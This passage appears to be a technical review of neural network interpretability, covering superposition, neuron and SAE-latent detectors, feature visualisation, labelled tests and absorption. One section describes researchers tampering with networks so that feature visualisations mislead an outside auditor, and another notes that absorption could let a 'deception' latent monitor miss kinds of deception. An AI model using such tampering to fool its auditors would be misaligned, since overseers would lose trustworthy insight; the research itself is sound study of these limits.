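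This may be weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because the toy model predicts sharing only for features that are rarely active, and most photographs contain curves. The ten neurons also resemble the single neuron in the four-feature example, which covers several features without telling them apart. The important difference is that the ten neurons cover closely related features.

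Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one concept, adds related ones, and then adds concepts related to those, as when the "iy" neuron grew to include "diy" and then "do it yourself". 高 gives another example, in which a neuron for rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might call the neuron polysemantic. But a long enough chain of plausible steps can connect almost any two things, so the chain is convincing only if researchers observe the intermediate stages during training, as Cammarata says he has.

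He extends the argument to language models, where he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Some researchers dispute that such models are now understandable. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Both figures could be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to explains little about how a model produces an answer.

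Part of the difficulty is that large models use too many neurons on each token for a person to read them all, even if each had a single clear meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

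### The residual stream and the neurons

Linda Linsefors takes a position between Cammarata's and the older view, arguing in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) that typical transformers compress features into almost orthogonal directions in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with room to spare doesn't need to compress its features.

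The residual stream needs compression much more than the neuron layer does. In Bricken and colleagues' model, 512 neurons add their output vectors to a stream of only 128 dimensions. At most 128 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another, even if every neuron has a single meaning. In a model with dozens of layers, every layer writes to the same stream.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The remaining reason is that a method called VPD, which breaks a network's MLP weights into components, found fewer active components than neurons. We would expect more components if the layer performed many more separate computations than it had neurons, although such a method can also miss some.

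There is other evidence for compression in the residual stream. Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of features would have to interact through this narrow channel, which creates accidental connections between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections they examined joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They later trained a one-layer transformer to measure whether individual connections of this kind helped or harmed the model's predictions.

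The evidence about neurons is more mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Linsefors. A neuron's output vector can change only in sign and strength, so a neuron shared by two unrelated features should add something of both whenever it is active. Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to it. This helps explain how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition, since twenty neurons with one meaning each can form more than a million combinations.

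The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is harder to explain on Linsefors's view. The four-feature example shows how such a neuron could arise without superposition, but then it should be difficult for the model to distinguish Korean from HTTP requests using that layer. Yet Bricken and colleagues' SAEs recovered much more specific latents from the same 512 neurons.

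### From toy models to trained networks

In a toy model the researchers supply the features themselves, so they can check which ones the network stores and how. Elhage and colleagues could therefore show that superposition can arise through ordinary training. They couldn't tell how often it occurs in language models, because they had chosen the number of features and their sparsity themselves. They wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks. Chan adds that the toy model's loss penalises even very small false signals, which a real network can probably learn to ignore.

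Researchers can misinterpret a toy model even when they know its features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a model that appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, apparently by computing in superposition. The paper traces the model's advantage over computing one function per neuron to an unintended term in the training targets, which mixed the inputs. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the term. A later version of the model, trained with a different loss, probably does compute in superposition.

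The theories are more useful for real networks where their predictions differ. In the two-feature calculation, sharing a dimension adds error only when both features are active, so superposition should favour combinations of features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Recursive generalization should produce combinations of related features. A neuron for several foreign languages fits both theories, because languages are related but seldom appear in the same sentence. A neuron for citations and Korean fits superposition better, unless someone can find the intermediate steps between them. Retraining the same network from a different random start would help test the theories. Korean should end up sharing a neuron with something quite different if the original grouping was arbitrary, but with related features if the grouping came from generalization.

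## Detectors found by looking at examples: names, people, places and objects

Testing theories about which concepts share a neuron requires knowing what neurons in real networks respond to. The oldest method is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most. It is still a common first step, including for SAE latents such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Reading the top examples

The researcher runs a large collection of images or text through the network, records the unit's activation on each input, and sorts the inputs by activation, highest first. They look at the first ten or hundred and try to name what these have in common. If the top images all contain lamps, the working hypothesis is that the unit detects lamps.

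Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used online workers to do the naming. They studied a network that had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any labels for the objects in them. Their procedure for each unit was as follows:

1. Run about 200,000 images through the network and keep those with the highest activations.
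2. Make about 5,000 copies of each of these images, each with a small patch covered in a different place, and record how much the activation changes. This identifies the part of the image that matters.
3. Show workers the relevant parts of the top 60 images. Ask them to name the common theme and mark any images that don't fit it.
4. Calculate the unit's precision, which is the share of images that fit.

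To catch careless workers, the team mixed in three images that the workers had to reject. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Of the 256 units in the last layer of this kind, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to a particular type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how much the object helps to tell scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it is (0.54).

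This precision measures specificity only at the highest activations. It covers the top 60 of 200,000 images, or 0.03%, so a unit could score 100% and still respond to something quite different at half the activation of those images.

The workers were also free to choose any phrase, which brings back the problem of grain. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a fixed list of 1,197 concepts instead, with images in which people had labelled the individual pixels. For each unit, they marked the image positions with the highest 0.5% of activations and compared them with the pixels labelled for each concept:

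$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area both marked and labelled}}{\text{area marked, labelled or both}}$$

A unit counted as a detector if this ratio, the intersection over union, was above 0.04. The method makes high scores difficult, so this threshold is less lenient than it sounds. If an object covers 5% of the total area and a unit's marked positions cover 0.5%, the unit can't score above 0.1, even if every marked position is on the object. Among last-layer units that people had already found interpretable, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

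In the same study, the team replaced a layer's 256 units with random combinations of them that preserved all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This contradicts the earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that single neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, later found a unit for aeroplanes in another scene network. The network's training categories included airfields and hangars, but not planes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, a different collection of images, sorted by object. A simple threshold on the unit separated aeroplanes from other things with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on planes and on everything else), compared with 50% for chance.

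That is good evidence that the unit is related to aeroplanes, but weak evidence that it is specific to them. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the unit is equally accurate on aeroplanes and on other images, about 14% of the other images exceed the threshold, and they outnumber the aeroplanes above it by more than 80 to one. A higher threshold would presumably lower that ratio. These networks are now mostly of historical interest, but the difference between responding to something and responding only to it matters for every later example too.

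### Images made to excite a unit

Top photographs have another weakness, which is that things in photographs occur together. Most pictures of flying aeroplanes also contain sky, so a sky detector and an aeroplane detector could have similar top examples. Feature visualisation, the technique behind the cat-and-car images, tries to avoid this by building an image from random noise. Each step updates the image $\mathbf{x}$ to raise the unit's activation $a_u$:

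$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, a_u(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, a_u$ gives the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Researchers usually add terms that favour natural-looking images.

The resulting visualisation approximates the input that the unit responds to most strongly, but knowing where a function has its maximum reveals very little about its other values. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that if nothing else is known about a unit, its visualisations can't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to a new image, even of whether that response will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

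They also built networks with misleading visualisations. In one, they added a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation. A new unit receives signals from a feather unit and a doughnut unit, and the classifier blocks the doughnut signal on photographs and the feather signal on artificial images. The new unit responds to feathers whenever the network is used normally, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. When they did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy.

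These effects require tampering with the network, so they mainly concern an outside auditor who doesn't trust its developer. A third experiment, on an ordinary InceptionV1, is more worrying for everyday research. The team visualised the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared how the visualisations and real photographs activated the earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, a visualisation and a photograph of the same class produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of unrelated classes. The visualisation seems to activate the final unit through different processing than a photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. Their result weakens the original case for calling the cat-and-car neuron polysemantic, which relied partly on such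 images.

### People and regions in CLIP

The best-known detectors for people are in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the part of CLIP that processes images that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. An earlier detector for people, in InceptionV1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

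The team first looked at visualisations of each neuron, along with the images and the English words, rendered as pictures, that activated it most. They judged 76% (±12 percentage points) of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, and another 18% polysemantic with some interpretable parts.

They then examined a few neurons over a wider range of activations. For one that seemed to represent Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand. More than 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him. To compare people in a similar setting, they gathered photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone. Photographs of Trump's associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon also activated the neuron, though less than those of Trump.

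Images related to black and gay rights made the neuron's activation negative, which surprised the researchers. They had only four such images, so they searched the web for ten more on each subject, without checking the activations first, and found the same effect. This is a better test than looking at the top examples alone, because the researchers stated the hypothesis before they chose the images.

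Region neurons offered an unusual check. When the team showed CLIP an unlabelled world map, many of these neurons responded to the appropriate part of it. Goh and colleagues estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition. Some responses followed from meaning, while others seemed to depend on spelling:

| Neuron | Some of the things that activate it |
|---|---|
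| Spider-Man | The character in photographs and drawings, spiders, the written word "spider" |
| Yellow | The colour, and the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Northern Hemisphere | Bears, moose, coniferous forest, the northern third of a world map |
| Entrepreneurship | Entrepreneurship, and California on a map |
| Angel | Angels, the written words "Los Angeles", and California on a map |
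| Philadelphia | Philadelphia, the Philippines, the name Philip |

Goh and colleagues called neurons like the last one "conjoined", because their subjects overlap in one superficial respect and are otherwise unrelated. They suggested that such neurons might be left over from a stage of training when the network couldn't yet tell the subjects apart. Cammarata, who worked on the study, now traces his theory of recursive generalization to it.

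A network can represent a concept without having a neuron for it. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the research, reports that CLIP could often recognise the team's own photographs of San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but that the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They supposed that the information was in a direction or some more complicated structure. Neurons like those in CLIP can also form without its kind of training. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports neurons that respond to particular image content in a transformer originally trained only on text.

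### Names and word classes in language models

An early approach for text was to start from labels and look for neurons that matched them. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied recurrent translation and language models, which transformers have since largely replaced. They used automatic taggers to label the words in 20,000 sentences, for example as verbs or locations, and trained a classifier to predict these labels from the neurons' activations. A penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights towards zero, and they ranked the neurons by the size of the remaining weights.

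Determiners such as "the" and conjunctions such as "and" depended on relatively few neurons, while verbs and locations, which are open-ended classes, were spread over many more. The study therefore found groups of neurons associated with place names rather than a single neuron for all place names.

The classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on English parts of speech for the translation model, but giving each word its most common tag reached 91.6%. A classifier that recognised individual words would do almost as well as one that recognised word classes, so a high-ranking "verb neuron" may partly be a neuron for some common verbs.

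In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched transformers for single neurons that could predict a label on their own. Several seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport. The team then calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to the sport in general, including athletes' names. The supposed hockey neuron was better described as a neuron for Canada.

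The first interpretation came from the choice of test data, because neurons for hockey players, hockey and Canada can all look the same when tested only on a list of people's names. The team also found a neuron for French text that responds to French names within text in other languages, which could be a mistake or a sign that the concept is broader than "text in French".

In 2026, Cammarata described neurons in language models that detect Trump and the Titanic. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages. The Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, which overlaps with what activates the Trump neuron in CLIP, although that neuron processes images rather than text. This overlap suggests that the weak activations reflect real associations in the training data, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because Cammarata also made the activation plots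 for the CLIP neuron.

### Cells for one actress or one landmark

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's person neurons with cells that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues had reported in the human brain in 2005. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains that researchers can record from single cells in the human brain because surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients for clinical reasons. The patients in the 2005 study had epilepsy that drugs could not control.

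One cell responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. In later recordings, some cells also responded to a person's written and spoken name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell for the actress Halle Berry that responded even when a Catwoman mask covered her face, and *The Value of Failure in Science* mentions similar responses to the Sydney Opera House.

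Eighty pictures can't establish that the brain has an Aniston cell, although that is the obvious interpretation. Suppose the pictures were a random sample of everything the patient could recognise. A cell that responded to 3.7% of those things would have about a 5% chance of not responding to any of the 80. If the patient could recognise 20,000 things, that cell would respond to about 740 of them. The small number of cells recorded makes the obvious interpretation even less likely, because the researchers would have been extraordinarily lucky to find the only cell in the brain that responded to Aniston.

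Some of the cells also responded to other people or places. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not to Aniston beside her former husband, Brad Pitt. Another cell fired for both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks, according to *A theory of the brain*. A cell for Oprah Winfrey also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Quian Quiroga does not regard these as "grandmother cells", the hypothetical cells that would each represent one familiar person.

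Researchers who study artificial networks can test every neuron on billions of inputs, which makes it much easier for them to find a second or third thing that a neuron responds to. They lose much of this advantage if they look only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.

### What the top examples leave out

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They examined the vector that the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model, produces for each sentence. They called the vector's 768 coordinates neurons, although these are not MLP neurons.

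The Quora sentences that activated coordinate 221 most strongly were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and probably not looked for others.

To measure how common this was, the team collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without being told whether it contained top examples or a random selection.

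| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top examples were therefore mostly real, but they didn't carry over from one dataset to another. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

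Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Similarly, many of Italy's northernmost towns are German-speaking and Australia's are tropical, although "north" doesn't mean either of those things. Some unusual sentences also recurred, including a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was among the top ten for 56 coordinates, but the illusion persisted when the team removed the most unusual sentences. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.

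The result doesn't transfer directly to MLP neurons. BERT's architecture gives no special role to the coordinates of its final vector, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. In the image network that Bau and Zhou's team tested, random combinations did far worse than single units. But the advice to check an interpretation on several datasets applies to any kind of unit.

The size of a dataset can change what a neuron appears to detect. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to many unrelated phrases, including the end of "prime factors". When they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would probably conclude that the neuron detects a German word fragment.

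A neuron can also respond to different things at weak and strong activations. One CLIP neuron responds most strongly to the flags and country names of part of Africa, but at medium activations, which are much more common, it responds mainly to people of African descent. Goh and colleagues found this by labelling more than 400 images from across the neuron's range without seeing the activations. A monitor that used this neuron and was labelled from its top examples would be described as detecting references to a region, but it would often sort people by ethnicity.

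Researchers can overlook a neuron's rare second meaning even when they examine its strong activations. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, found a neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with almost 50 times as many examples of one behaviour as of another. A random sample of 20 of these examples would include none of the rarer behaviour about two times in three, and a sample of 100 would include none about one time in seven.

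Foote's remedy is to collect up to 100 examples that activate a neuron to at least 75% of its maximum, without favouring the strongest, and to sort them automatically. For each example, he multiplies every number that enters the neuron by the corresponding weight. The sum of these products largely determines the activation, but he compares the products individually because they show what the neuron was responding to. If two examples reach the same total through very different products, the method puts them in different groups. This makes a rare behaviour easier to spot, provided the sample contains at least one example of it.

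## Testing a unit against labelled text: specificity and sensitivity

A labelled test avoids the main weakness of top examples because it counts everything that activates a unit and everything that should have activated it. Suppose a unit seems to detect place names, and 10,000 tokens in a million-token text belong to place names. The unit is active on 8,000 tokens, of which 7,200 belong to place names.

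| | Place name | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Unit inactive | 2,800 | 989,200 | 992,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The specificity is 7,200 / 8,000 = 90%, and the sensitivity is 7,200 / 10,000 = 72%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.72}{0.90 + 0.72} = 0.80$$

A unit needs both high specificity and high sensitivity to get a high F1. A unit active on every token would have 100% sensitivity but only 1% specificity, giving it an F1 of 0.02. Accuracy is much less useful here, because the location unit classifies 99.6% of tokens correctly, but a unit that was never active would still classify 99% correctly.

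The result also depends on the mix of text. The unit is active on 0.08% of the tokens that aren't place names. In a test on 10,000 place-name tokens and 10,000 random others, the unit would wrongly respond to about eight of the others, and its specificity would appear to be 99.9%. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector for the titles of research papers. By raw count, paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which are rare enough to have little effect on a score that treats everything other than paper titles alike.

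### Place, proper noun or capital letter

Nearly all place names begin with a capital letter, so a unit for capital letters could look like a fairly good detector of places if most of the other tokens in the test are lower-case words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same difficulty with politicians. A unit for politicians looks the same as a unit for people if the other examples are random tokens, and the same as a unit for politics in general if all the examples are people's names.

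The remedy is to choose examples on which the competing interpretations disagree. A language model reads from left to right, so the words that settle the meaning have to come before the word being tested, which is the last word in each of these invented examples:

| Text | Place | Proper noun | Capitalised word |
|---|---|---|---|
| She caught the train to Washington | Active | Active | Active |
| The first president was George Washington | Inactive | Active | Active |
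| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | Active | Active | Active |
| Christmas recipes: Roast Turkey | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| For lunch they ate turkey | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| we flew home from istanbul | Active | Active | Inactive |

Even a unit that matched the "place" column throughout might represent something narrower, such as places people travel to. Some cases also have no clear label. In "a spokesman for Washington", "Washington" refers to a government, so two careful people could label it differently.

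In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of this kind on SAEs for GPT-2. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, such as the space astronauts walk in and the space between someone's teeth. They checked whether the same latent was the most active one on the word in both sentences. Ideally, the most active latent would differ exactly when the meanings differ.

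SAEs with an ordinary ReLU had the best F1 scores, ahead of two newer designs: JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK, which keeps only the largest few. Researchers introduced those designs to improve the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so improving it doesn't guarantee that latents separate meanings better. But the test doesn't reveal what the latents represent, since a latent that activates on any word after "outer" could help an SAE pass.

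### The Arabic-script latent

Labels are easiest to get when a program can assign them. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script for their most detailed case study because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. The concept is the script rather than the language, so text in Farsi and Urdu also counts.

The Arabic latent's specificity is 81% overall but only 25% at its weakest activations. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between its activation and the label was 0.74. When two yes-or-no quantities are both rare, their correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, which gives 0.80 for the constructed location unit. This approximation applies less directly to the Arabic latent, because its activation varies in strength and strong activations contribute more to the correlation.

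Some of the latent's misses follow a pattern. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and another Arabic-script latent was active in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. The latent is usually active only on the second token, while a different latent is active on the first. The whole SAE therefore covers Arabic script better than this latent alone.

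To check whether the latent affected the model's predictions, the team subtracted its contribution throughout a passage and ran the rest of the model. Predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and they worsened more where the latent had been more active. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. Matching the latent to labels alone couldn't have shown that it affected predictions, because a latent might follow a pattern in the text that the model never uses.

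The team also checked whether the SAE had simply copied an existing Arabic neuron. They searched each neuron's top examples and looked for the neuron whose activity most closely follows the latent's. Neither search found an Arabic neuron. The second is more convincing, because a neuron could respond to Arabic without having Arabic text among its top twenty examples.

Finally, they trained a second model on the same text from a different random start and gave it its own SAE. One of the new latents had a correlation of 0.91 with the original latent. It was also more specific at low activations, which suggests that at least some of the first latent's weak responses to other text aren't needed to represent the script.

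### When the label is at fault

Bricken and colleagues tested three more latents in the same way, with lower correlations for two of them:

| Latent | Correlation with label | What the label counts | Main reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | Strings of A, T, C and G | The label leaves out sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Arabic characters | Other latents cover "al-" and the first part of split characters |
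| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Hebrew characters | Another latent covers the first part of split characters; the label leaves out spaces and punctuation in Hebrew text |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Strings that look like random letters, digits, + and / | The label includes hexadecimal numbers, which have their own latent; another latent covers single digits |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the latents, because the labels differ in quality. When the team examined cases where the DNA latent and its label disagreed, the latent was indicating DNA in all but two. For example, it was active on "TGG AGT", which the label missed because of the space. It was also active just before a sequence began, where DNA was the correct prediction. The base64 latent has a correlation of only 0.38 with its label but 0.85 with its counterpart in the second model, and such a close match would be unlikely if the latent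 were merely erratic.

Bad labels can make a perfect unit look imperfect. Suppose a unit is active on every place name and nothing else, but the labels come from an imperfect automatic tagger. The unit's measured specificity is the share of real place names that the tagger finds, and its measured sensitivity is the share of the tagger's place-name labels that are correct. The pilot study *Is 'Hope' a person or an idea?* (2025) tested taggers on deliberately ambiguous names. NLTK, a widely used language-processing toolkit, found 62.5% of the locations, and 62.5% of its location labels were correct. Tested against NLTK's labels on that text, a perfect location unit would have a measured specificity and sensitivity of 62.5%.

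Labels can also be accurate but too narrow. *ToMMeR* (2025) describes a small detector that uses a large language model to find mentions of entities of any kind. On CoNLL 2003, a standard collection that labels only certain types of entity, it found 94.8% of the labelled mentions, but only 33.6% of what it marked had a label. A language model using a broad definition of "entity" classified 92% of the detector's output as correct.

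Changing the label after seeing the results is risky, so the revised label needs to be tested on new text. A researcher who keeps widening the concept to include the unit's false positives will eventually reach 100% specificity, even if the concept ends up as just a list of the tokens on which the unit is active.

### Sparse probing

The case studies above start with a unit and look for a label that fits. Gurnee and colleagues worked in the other direction, with a method called sparse probing. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so it can establish that the layer contains some information without identifying the neurons responsible. A sparse probe may use only $k$ neurons, and with $k = 1$ it has to pick a single one. One version works as follows:

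1. Label a collection of text for the concept and record every neuron's activation.
2. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between text with the concept and text without it.
3. Train a classifier on these neurons, drop those with the smallest weights, and retrain. Repeat until $k$ neurons remain.
4. Measure the classifier's specificity, sensitivity and F1 on text that it didn't see in training.

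The team applied this to more than 100 labels and seven language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. One neuron they found seemed to detect French. They had first averaged each neuron's activation over whole passages, which can't distinguish a neuron that detects French from one that detects only French nouns. When they recorded this neuron's activation on individual tokens, it was active on French text in general and on little else, apart from French names and similar words in other languages.

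They also set such neurons to zero. In the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the loss on French rose by only 0.2%. A model can therefore depend very little on a neuron that closely matches a label.

A mismatch between specificity and sensitivity can suggest a better interpretation. A neuron with high sensitivity but low specificity may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than the label. For example, one neuron was active on every passive verb in the test, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles like "written" in "the letter written yesterday". A neuron with high specificity but low sensitivity probably represents something narrower than the label. Another neuron responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive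 ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, but the responses of both are far from random.

Contrasts that are too narrow can be as misleading as random examples. The team looked for neurons that responded to phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases, and found many that did so almost perfectly. On ordinary text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One of them was the neuron from the previous section that responded to "prime factors" and "Schönhe". A good test therefore needs both close contrasts, such as Washington the city and Washington the president, and a large amount of ordinary text.

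A single-neuron test can also fail when a small group of neurons represents the concept well. Three neurons in one model all responded to "social security", but each also responded to many other things, which mostly differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. This is some of the better evidence for superposition in MLP neurons, at least in the early layers, and it counts against Linsefors's view that superposition is mostly confined to the residual stream.

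### Absorption

Latents have a sensitivity problem that comes from how researchers train SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested latents on the first letters of words, because the correct labels are beyond dispute. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe on the same activations classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead.

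The team call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" each have a direction of length 1, at right angles to each other. The word "short" has both features, so its activation vector is the sum of the two directions and has length √2. If two latents represent the word, their activations add up to a penalty of 2. If the "short" latent points along the sum, that latent alone can represent the word, with a penalty of about 1.41 and no loss of accuracy. This works because "short" always starts with S, so the latent never has to represent one feature without the other.

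Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only with another, the latent for the more general feature did not fire whenever the more specific one was present.

They also checked that the "short" latent carried the information about spelling. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After they removed the part of its direction that pointed along "starts with S", setting it to zero had little effect.

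Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those that allow fewer to be active at once. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. The benchmark SAEBench uses a related score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example: if the main latent is active on seven of ten words that start with S, and other latents cover the remaining three, the score is 30%.

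The missing "al-" in the Arabic case looks like absorption, although Bricken and colleagues didn't test for it. A latent with such gaps can still be monosemantic, since it needn't respond to anything unrelated. But the gaps are dangerous in monitoring, because someone who used a "deception" latent to watch a model could miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own latents. The "deception" latent's top examples wouldn't show that these kinds were missing.

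### Measuring sensitivity without labels

Most concepts are not as easy to label as first letters. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated sensitivity without labels. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 snippets that activated the latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

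Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven SAE designs compared. In one large SAE, 1,347 latents had automatic descriptions that predicted their activations well. Most studies would have counted these latents as good detectors, but 82 of them had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

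To check whether the new texts were similar enough to a latent's usual examples, the team mixed those that had failed to activate it with genuine examples and asked people to judge them without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones.

These averages are probably too favourable, because the team left out latents that were rarely active or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of latents in the largest SAEs. The test can also miss absorption. If the new texts for "starts with S" contain a variety of words, few will contain "short", so failing to respond to that word every time hardly changes the average.

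### Comparing SAEs with the models they explain

The studies so far mostly examine latents on their own. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with the underlying models on five labelled datasets. For each concept in a dataset, they found the 80 units with the highest average activation, then calculated how many of these units the concepts shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma 2 2B and about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents.

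A unit can be active for several concepts but at different strengths, so they also defined a separability score. Let $p_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activation on concept $i$, $\bar p$ the average of these distributions over $k$ concepts, and $H$ the entropy in bits, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

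The score is 0 if a unit's activations look the same for every concept and 1 if its activations for different concepts never overlap. For types of named entity, the average score rose from 0.308 in the model to 0.581 in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 latents and 0.621 in one with 65,000. Higher scores also correlated with more selective removal of a concept from the model's predictions (0.77 for methods that only partly suppress activations).

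The comparison is less favourable to SAEs than it first appears. The study uses "neurons" to mean coordinates of the model's hidden state, not MLP neurons. As with BERT's sentence vectors, there is little reason to expect those coordinates to have single meanings, so the results provide little evidence in the dispute about MLP neurons. The score is also automatically 1 for any unit that is active for only one of the concepts, so a latent active on just two words in the whole dataset would get a perfect score if both were nouns.

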